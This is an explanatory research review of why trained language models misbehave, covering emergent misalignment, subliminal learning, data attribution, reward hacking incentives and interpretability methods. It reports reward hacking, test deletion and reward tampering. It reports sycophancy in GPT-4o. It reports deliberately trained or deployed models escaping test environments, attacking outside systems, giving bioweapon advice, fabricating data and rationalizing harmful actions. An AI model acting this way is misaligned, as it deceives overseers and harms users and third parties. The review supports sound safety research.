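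A search for training documents that resemble the misbehavior would have missed this dataset, because none of its 6,000 answers mentions murder or enslaving humans. Other narrow datasets have since produced the same effect, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Betley and colleagues also produced it with number sequences generated by a model they had told to be evil. These sequences often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

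The format also matters when a developer tries to remove the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who diluted the harmful examples with harmless ones or fine-tuned the model on harmless data afterward. The model then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data. Someone who relied on the general tests would wrongly conclude that the harmful examples no longer had any effect.

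Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that a coding model with 32 billion weights kept improving at its task after misalignment appeared, and they concluded that early stopping would not be a simple solution. Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping avoided misalignment in most cases while preserving over 90% of task performance. The two findings may be compatible, since a developer could accept a model that is slightly worse at coding but safer.

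Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on earlier training as an assistant. The insecure code caused the change, but what the model had already learned seems to have helped determine the form the change took. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterward.

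### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a person who reads the training data can see that something is wrong with it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from data that looks harmless.

"Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) describes experiments with two copies of the same model. The researchers gave one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation in the required format. When the teacher preferred owls, fine-tuning the other copy, the student, on these lists raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favorite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Students did not change in this way when their teacher had no special preference or preferred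 another animal.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, had it generate the lists, and removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students with well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed all wrong answers and any reasoning that showed signs of misalignment. About 8% of the students' answers were still misaligned, versus less than 1% in the comparison groups.

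Two results count against the explanation that the numbers contained a subtle code for the trait that the filters missed. Showing a model the same lists in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect. The trait also generally failed to pass between different kinds of models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues prove that shared starting weights can produce the effect. In a simplified version of the argument, a teacher takes one small training step, Δ, which lowers its error on some task. A student with the same starting weights then learns to imitate the teacher's output on an unrelated input. Let **J** be the matrix describing how the output on that input changes with each weight. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about **J**Δ. If the student minimizes the squared difference, its step is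 proportional to **J**ᵀ**J**Δ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to |**J**Δ|², which cannot be negative. Unless it is zero, the student moves partly in the same direction as the teacher, and so also improves on the teacher's task.

This argument holds whatever the unrelated input contains. But it covers only a single small step, and real fine-tuning takes many. It also does not predict which traits will be passed on in practice. With some open models, particular animals showed no effect, and Cloud and colleagues do not know why.

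METR proposes running classifiers over training data, but these results limit what that can find. A classifier for violent or deceptive text would find nothing in a list of filtered numbers. Influence methods might do better, because they use gradients rather than the meaning of the text, but Cloud and colleagues did not test them. A simpler safeguard is to keep records of which model generated each dataset. Such records could show that a misaligned copy of the same model wrote the numbers, which can't be learned from the numbers themselves. That explanation is short and understandable, and it predicts that numbers from a well-behaved copy would be harmless.

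### Finding the data and explaining its effect

Researchers can show that a model would not have learned a behavior without certain data, yet not know why the data had that effect. Betley and colleagues trained comparable models without insecure code, which established that the insecure code caused their model's misalignment. Their explanation is that the assistant's apparent intent matters. The comparison with insecure code that users had requested supports this explanation but does not prove it. A developer can remove a harmful dataset without knowing why it is harmful, but needs the explanation to recognize the next one in advance, because harmful datasets can look as different as bad medical advice and insecure code.

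Even finding the data behind a behavior becomes difficult when influence is spread over very many examples. MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the influences of its members, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that these predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data. Redundant examples can make the sum badly wrong. Suppose that *n* similar documents make a model misbehave at a rate of *n*/(*n* + 50). With 1,000 documents, the rate is about 95%. Removing one document lowers it by less than 0.005 percentage points, so adding up the individual influences predicts that removing all 1,000 would leave a rate of about 91%, when the rate would actually fall to zero.

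Lee and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Their arithmetic data included worked examples, which set out each step of a calculation. Some blocks of these examples strongly helped the model on the test and others strongly harmed it, so their average influence was close to zero. Lee and colleagues then resumed training from a checkpoint where the model was just beginning to solve the test problems, but without any worked examples. In three runs with different seeds, the model solved none of the 200 problems by the end. When they instead removed the same amount of data at random, it solved an average of 148.

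Individual blocks of data ranked differently from run to run, but the kinds of data that mattered stayed the same. Investigators could therefore use attribution to find suspicious kinds of data, then retrain from a checkpoint with each kind removed in turn. This takes far fewer runs than testing every document, and it detects the effect of redundant examples if the investigator groups them together.

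Even this result does not establish why removing the worked examples had an effect. The examples had the same format as the test questions, so without them the model may have lost training in combining operations, practice with the format, or both. Lee and colleagues could separate these explanations by rewriting the worked examples in another format and retraining the model.

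## Explaining misbehavior by what training rewarded

Developers steer RL mainly through the scores given to a model's outputs, so investigators of RL-trained models often look for an incentive rather than individual training examples. They argue that training rewarded a certain kind of behavior and that the model behaves that way as a result. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have all proposed such explanations.

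### What an incentive explanation claims

Let X be a kind of conduct, such as deleting a software test that fails. An investigator who explains a model's habit of doing X by an incentive is making four claims:

- The model sometimes did X during training.
- Attempts with X scored better on average than attempts at the same tasks without it.
- The resulting updates made X more likely.
- The situation in which the model later misbehaved was similar enough for the habit to carry over.

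An equation for a simplified form of RL connects the scores to the spread of X. Let *p* be the probability that the model does X, *r*₁ the average score when it does, and *r*₀ the average score when it does not. Each update then changes *p* by

Δ*p* = η *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the updates. If X scores better than the alternatives, *p* rises, and if it scores worse, *p* falls. Rare conduct spreads slowly. When *p* is 0.001, the same difference in score raises it about 250 times more slowly than when *p* is 0.5. Conduct that never occurs doesn't spread at all, however well it would have scored. A reward therefore can't explain X by itself, because pretraining or some other earlier stage has to make the model try X at least occasionally.

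### The comparison with natural selection

Biologists use almost the same equation for the spread of an inherited trait, with reproductive success in place of the score. They also distinguish between the evolutionary and the immediate causes of a behavior. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started to fly south on the night of August 25. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass had just arrived. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so selection had also favored birds that left. Mayr called the daylight and the cold air proximate causes of the flight, and the history of selection an ultimate cause.

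In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behavior, distinguished four questions about a behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. An answer to one doesn't replace an answer to another. An incentive explanation of a trained model's behavior resembles an answer to the question about survival. It identifies what the behavior achieved under past selection but not the mechanism that produces it, much as Darwin could explain adaptation without knowing how heredity worked.

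Such an explanation can be useful even if nobody has looked inside the network. In February 2026, during the RL of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. The notes seem senseless in the transcript of a task without a reviewer. Anthropic's explanation is that other training prompts did include one and the habit spread from those tasks. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behavior, and changed the tasks.

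Biologists usually have to reconstruct selection pressures from fossils and comparisons between species. A developer that keeps its training records has every attempt and its score, so it can check whether a behavior occurred, was rewarded and became more common.

### Why GPT-4o flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that GPT-4o became flattering because of what its training rewarded. OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update of April 25, 2025 added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory (stored information about the user) and fresher training data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.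 User feedback probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. If both are added with 20% each, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04 points. The numbers are invented and OpenAI names only one new signal, but the example shows why testing each change separately could miss the problem.

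OpenAI has good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal did. It could compare the updated model with the previous version, to which it returned a few days later, but that comparison tests the whole update. OpenAI describes no training run that kept the other changes and left out the thumbs-up signal, or that restored the weight of the primary signal. It had tested the changes individually before combining them, but none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked flattery. A trial with a small number of users could not make up for this, because they liked the new model, as one would expect if a preference for agreeable answers was part of the cause.

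The evidence about memory is weaker still. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory would be the easiest part to test, because it adds text to the model's input and an investigator can run the same model without that text. Testing the rewards requires new training runs, eight to cover every combination of the three changes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It is a plausible hypothesis about a known set of causes, but the experiments that would separate their effects are missing.

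### Creating the incentive on purpose

A developer can test an incentive explanation by adding the suspected incentive to training and checking whether the behavior appears. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in its coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. This resembles the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced with insecure code, except that Anthropic's model learned the bad behavior through reinforcement learning instead of by copying chosen examples.

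In August 2026, Anthropic summarized a further experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. The researchers trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 RL environments, each combining a task with its surroundings and a grader. All 80 came from Anthropic's real training, and in each one, either a model had cheated during at least one earlier run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The resulting model pursued high scores well beyond its training tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside parties' systems, tampered with its own reward function, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

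Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents reports results from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. The model could not complete its task honestly and could succeed only by going through another company's systems. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through reward-hacking training attacked those systems in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%), while eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did.

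These results are good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to serious misconduct elsewhere, since they compare the same model before and after the extra RL. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the environments' flaws from the effect of the extra RL itself. That would require giving another copy of the starting model the same amount of training in repaired versions of the 80 environments. The share of flawed environments was also unusually high. Every environment in the experiment could reward cheating, whereas Anthropic's spring 2026 review of its production environments flagged just over 10% for problems of all kinds.

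Showing that training rewards did cause a model's misbehavior is harder than showing that they can. Anthropic hypothesizes that imperfect training environments contributed to its real incidents, but says that cheating in training is not the sole cause. Its simulations only partly fit this hypothesis. Mythos 5 usually took severely harmful actions in the reconstruction of its own package incident, but it behaved like the other production models in the Hugging Face simulation. If Mythos 5 were a milder case of the deliberately trained model, one might expect some attacks in that simulation too. However, the Hugging Face prompt specified that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count as success, which may have affected Mythos 5 more than the deliberately trained model.

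Experiments on open models have been less consistent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports severe misalignment in some runs with Olmo models, but rates were not high in every run. Because training runs vary so much, an incentive may make wider misconduct more likely without making it certain.

### The search through Mythos 5's training

UK AISI suspected that training had favored conclusions that let a model finish its task. The suspicion came from errors Mythos 5 made when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer it had attacked was a real person. They catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found favored the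 conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. But the errors were observed in the finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about its training, as the investigators acknowledged.

Anthropic's researchers, who had the training records, used a language model to flag RL episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. For Mythos 5, they flagged 3.4% of episodes early in RL, 1.7% midway through and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation, and in only 0.5% it excused its conduct on the grounds that its surroundings weren't real.

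A separate scan found that excuse combined with reckless, dishonest or destructive acts in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes. These episodes were concentrated in tasks where the model used websites and applications through a graphical interface. Some of the tasks were faulty and could not be solved, and the model responded by guessing passwords, making up data or, in one case, paying with a coworker's credit card because it was in a "sandbox anyway". In certain tasks of this kind, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in RL to 0.14% late in RL.

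The equation above predicts that biased reasoning would have become more common if it had scored better than honest reasoning. It became less common, both overall and in the tasks most like the incident. For comparison, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) rewarded a small Llama model for conduct such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that forbade the same conduct. Motivated reasoning increased during training in all five settings. A simple explanation based on incentives would predict a similar trend in Anthropic's data.

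Several less simple versions of this explanation are still possible. The overall rate can fall while the behavior becomes more common in the tasks where it is rewarded. Suppose excuses are rewarded only in the 1% of tasks that are faulty. If the rate in those tasks rises from 20% to 80% while the rate in all the others falls from 3.2% to 1.2%, the overall rate falls from 3.4% to 2.0%, as Anthropic observed. The fall within the interface tasks is evidence against this version, but only for those tasks. A reward may also have slowed a decline that other training was causing. A developer could test whether the behavior was rewarded by comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task, which measures *r*₁ − *r*₀ directly instead of inferring its sign from the trend.

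Another possibility is that RL rewarded persistence on tasks without obstacles. The model would have needed no excuses during training and would have started making them only when it later met an obstacle. This is close to what happened in Howe and Carroll's experiment, where the conflicting principles appeared only in the tests. Anthropic's stress tests of saved checkpoints could detect this pattern, which a scan of training episodes would miss, but they give this explanation little support. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average severity of biased reasoning was about 5.2 for a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's RL and about 4.1 for the finished model. The tendency could still have grown in the first half of RL and then partly declined.

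Anthropic also raises the possibility that thousands of ordinary, well-behaved episodes taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The websites in its training really were simulated, so the model was right to say so. A search for misbehavior accompanied by an excuse would miss all of these episodes.

The flagged episodes may also be the wrong thing to count. The last column of the table gives the average severity of biased reasoning in Anthropic's stress tests of the finished models.

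| Model | Flagged early in RL | Midway | Late | Severity in stress tests (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | about 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild rationalizing late in training but the worst result in the tests. The mix of tasks differed between models, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that mild rationalizing in training predicts the severe kind. The rarer excuse about simulation shows the same mismatch. Late in training, it was more common in Opus 5 (0.21% of the relevant tasks) than in Mythos 5. Anthropic now suspects that leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 contributed to the problem, and a scan for bad incentives would not detect that omission.

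### Inferring the reward from the behavior

Investigators sometimes see a model cheat and infer that its training rewarded cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* warns against this inference. Whether a model is exploiting a flawed reward depends on the model, the reward it trained on and the reward its designers intended, so nobody can establish it from the model's behavior alone. The essay suggests that training a model to be eager to please, on conversations that offer no chance to cheat, could also make it cheat on tests later. This is speculation, but an experiment shows that the inference can fail.

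*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which researchers generated answers to coding problems in a context that drew the model's attention to cheating. They kept only the honest answers, then trained the model on them as though that context had been absent. The model became more likely to cheat, although training had reinforced no cheating. The researchers later found that half of the reasoning texts accompanying the honest answers mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

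*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method for reducing misbehavior without correcting the flawed reward. The model writes answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, and the researchers then train it on those answers as if the instructions had permitted misbehavior. In the paper's tests, this prevented models from learning to flatter, to write code that only passes incorrect tests, and to overwrite the program that evaluates them.

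Training rewards everything in a high-scoring attempt, including the reasoning and its relation to the prompt, so incentive explanations can still account for both results. A list of what the graders gave points for therefore does not fully describe the incentive.

### What the model learned to pursue

Even a complete record of the rewards given in training is consistent with many different models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. This is a case of underspecification, because both behaviors earn the same reward unless the coin is moved.

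Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three families of motives that could each produce the highest-scoring behavior when a language model is trained. The model might care about reward or something close to it. It might be scheming, which here means performing well to keep its influence after release and use it for other ends. Or it might have several narrower drives, such as making tests pass and agreeing with users, that together produce a high score. A developer who knows only what the graders rewarded can't tell which of these is true, and they could lead to very different behavior once the model is no longer graded.

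Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to a related inference from "training rewarded this" to "the model wants reward". In the common RL methods Turner considers, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not any of them concerned reward. If the goal in a training level is also the only red object, selecting for reward favors reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the idea that a creature must aim at whatever it was selected for. Evolution favored genes that spread, yet people don't generally organize their lives around spreading their genes.

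This objection doesn't refute the historical claim. "The model deletes failing tests because deleting them scored well" can be true of a model with no concept of a score, just as the warbler needs no concept of starvation. But the objection does rule out adding, without further evidence, that the model deletes tests in order to score well. The difference matters for prediction, because a model that deletes tests out of habit should keep doing so when it believes the deletions won't be rewarded, while a model that aims at the score should stop.

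Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what graders reward. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used a given style. If each copy favors the style it believes graders reward, its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

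They first checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. On one coding style, the difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The difference tended to grow as RL went on, but grew much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor also depended much more on what it believed graders rewarded.

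So RL did make one model more responsive to what it thought would score well, which could not have been established from the incentives alone. The measure does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that most reported cheating consists of unintended solutions to tasks, not attempts to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Anthropic researchers had tried to lead Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, but Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner is also less confident than in 2022, however, because language models already know what a reward is when RL begins, so RL could reinforce thoughts about it.

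The result of training also depends on the model in simpler ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that two open models, after fine-tuning on examples of some kinds of exploit, found about 35% of other kinds when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%, so the examples taught both models how to cheat but did not determine how readily they would do it.

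### An incentive for almost any behavior

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that when one adaptive explanation of a trait failed, their fellow biologists simply made up another. Explaining AI behavior by what training rewarded carries the same risk. Someone can say that training rewarded persistence when a model attacks strangers to finish a task, and that it rewarded the easy way out when the model stops too soon. Anthropic's scan of Mythos 5 found both tendencies in the same data, with nearly 19% of the flagged episodes involving a made-up excuse to give up. A theory that training favors task completion does not predict those episodes, and a broader theory that it favors convenience would have fitted almost any behavior.

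An explanation based on what training rewarded should be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. It should name the tasks where the misbehavior was rewarded, the alternative behavior that scored lower, and the other situations where the misbehavior should appear. The explanations of Mythos 5's behavior lead to different predictions about those situations. If RL taught the model to assume that its surroundings are always simulated, it should misread evidence about them even when nothing depends on the answer. If RL taught it to reach conclusions that let it continue, it should misread that evidence mainly when it has a task to finish.

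Anthropic's results give some support to the explanation based on finishing the task. The separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs from the incident had no task at stake, and they usually recognized a real system. But the copies also lacked the original prompt, and its statement that there was no internet access could explain some of the difference. A fairer comparison would give the copies that statement and the same outputs, with nothing to gain from either answer.

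## Looking for the cause inside the network

Knowing what training rewarded is not enough to identify the computation the model learned. The two explanations of how Mythos 5 misread its surroundings describe different computations, and someone with the weights can look for them directly. Software can record every intermediate number in a run and change any of them partway through. Finding the computations is still difficult because there are so many numbers and none are labeled.

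### Swapping activations between runs

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token's state is a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and each layer updates it by adding to the numbers. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Others come from neurons, simple units that each compute one number and add a fixed pattern to the list, scaled by that number.

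To test whether some part of this computation caused a behavior, an investigator has to change that part and see whether the behavior changes. A part can be active whenever the model misbehaves without causing the misbehavior. Holding down a speedometer needle does not slow the car, even though the needle rises whenever the car speeds up.

Activation patching makes this test by copying activations from one run into another. A standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". The steps are:

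1. Run the model on this sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, replacing the activations of one component with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back toward "Mary".

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% after the original sentence, 10% after the altered one and 55% after the altered one with the patch. Patching the component restores 45 of the 60 lost percentage points, or 75%. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the information that decides the answer.

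Patching in this direction tests whether a component is enough to bring a behavior back, while patching from the altered run into the original tests whether the behavior depends on that component. The results can disagree because networks can have backups, as Billy was for Suzy. In a 2022 study of this task in the small GPT-2 model, Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they disabled those heads, others that had been contributing little took over, so a but-for test would have understated the original heads' role.

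### Learned features and circuits

A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations instead of a single neuron, so that moving the state in that direction strengthens the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites each list of activations **h** as

**h** ≈ **b** + *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**d**ₙ,

where **b** is fixed, each **d** is a direction, and training pushes most of the *a*'s to zero. Researchers call the directions features and name each one by reading the texts on which its *a* is largest. They can then steer the model, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of one **d** while the model runs.

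Circuit tracing links features into a chain. Researchers choose an output, calculate how much each active feature contributed to it and to the other features, and discard the weak links. They then test the remaining links by intervention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had merely memorized a link from Dallas to Austin, the replacement should not have produced that answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons, which avoids training a second network.

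### Features that control emergent misalignment

The best evidence that these methods can find a cause of learned misbehavior comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which investigated why fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, made it malicious on other subjects. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They recorded how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

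Ten features had the strongest effects. The strongest of these responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character to get it to break its rules. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

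Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, so fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens that character, including its other habits. This would explain how coding examples that never mention murder can lead a model to recommend a hitman. It also fits their finding that merely rewarding wrong answers in RL had the same effect. A reward score contains too little information to teach a model a new character, but it could be enough to select one the model learned in pretraining.

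Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the interventions in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steering four open models with single features. Steering made well-behaved models give misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes a way to find such directions without an autoencoder. The researchers have a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as being evil, and again under instructions to avoid it. They then subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations brings out the trait. The further fine-tuning moves a model along the vector, the more strongly the model tends to show the trait afterward.

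A direction that researchers find in a misaligned model might be an effect of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists. It also compares each intervention with one on random directions, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behavior.

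Steering may not show what caused the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues set the steering strength by how much the model could tolerate, not by how much fine-tuning had raised the feature. Adding the feature therefore shows that it can cause misalignment, though perhaps at a higher level than fine-tuning produced. Subtracting it could also overshoot, since pushing a model away from villainy might improve its answers even if something else had made them bad. A closer test would reset the feature in the misaligned model to its exact value before fine-tuning and change nothing else.

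A single feature also does not explain all of the misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. As a test, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its other characters unchanged. If the assistant still became harmful, that would suggest a malicious character can take over without such a collapse.

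Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They knew what the misbehavior was and could trigger it at will, and only a short fine-tuning separated the two models they compared. Someone investigating a frontier model would usually have to compare checkpoints separated by long and varied training, and the behavior might appear only once in thousands of runs.

### Several explanations for one network

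Causal abstraction is a stricter method that tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One obvious algorithm first checks whether the first pair matches and stores the answer, yes or no, as an intermediate variable. A researcher looks for a part of the network's activations that corresponds to this variable, then copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another. The researcher uses the algorithm to predict what the output should now be. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches this prediction.

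Even a perfect score may not show that a network uses the proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Different inputs normally produce different activations, so a flexible enough translation can recover the whole input, run the algorithm itself, and choose activations that lead to the required output. The researcher then credits the network with computation done by the translation. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with language models whose weights were still random.

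Simple translations do not remove the problem entirely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that every candidate explanation could be checked. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed in several ways, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Two candidate algorithms each passed the causal test perfectly in several places in the network. When they started from parts of the network instead of candidate algorithms, they found many parts that could compute the function alone, and several valid interpretations of each. The network may therefore not normally use a given part to produce a behavior, even if that part can reproduce it alone.

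An intervention can also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) with a network that has three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is zero times the first unit, plus twice the second, plus the third. The output therefore equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit.

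Suppose a researcher patches the direction in which the first two units rise together, copying its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The units hold (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it is 5. The average of the first two units is 0.5 with input 1 and 2.5 with input 5, so the patch adds 2 to each of them and leaves (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patched direction normally carried the input to the output. But the first unit does not affect the output, and the second is always zero in normal use. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in real language models.

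Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that these illusions came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions, and that their definition of an illusion would also rule out sensible explanations. Whoever is right, a researcher can check whether the patched activations ever occur in ordinary runs. In the example they do not, because the second unit never holds a 2.

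Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply if researchers allow only linear translations. This restriction assumes that networks store concepts as directions, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. Another safeguard is to try the same method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

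Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts the network's behavior or lets people control it. This standard would satisfy a developer who only wants to suppress a toxic persona, but it is less satisfactory when the choice of remedy depends on which explanation is true. Suppose that in one account, Mythos 5 represented its targets as real and attacked them anyway, and in another, it never represented them as real. Both accounts might predict the same attacks in every transcript anyone has tested, but the model would have known about the harm only if the first were true.

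### Internal evidence about Mythos 5

Anthropic used two tools to compare what Mythos 5 wrote during the package incident with its activations at the time. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a body of text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a plain-English paragraph meant to describe an activation.

Both tools found some signs of doubt that the model did not express. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, although the model wrote no such hedges. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA gave a signal that the surroundings were real. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout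 page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

The NLA's descriptions also suggested that the model was rationalizing. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5, when questioned, called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), the descriptions mentioned rationalization in at least three of five attempts. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

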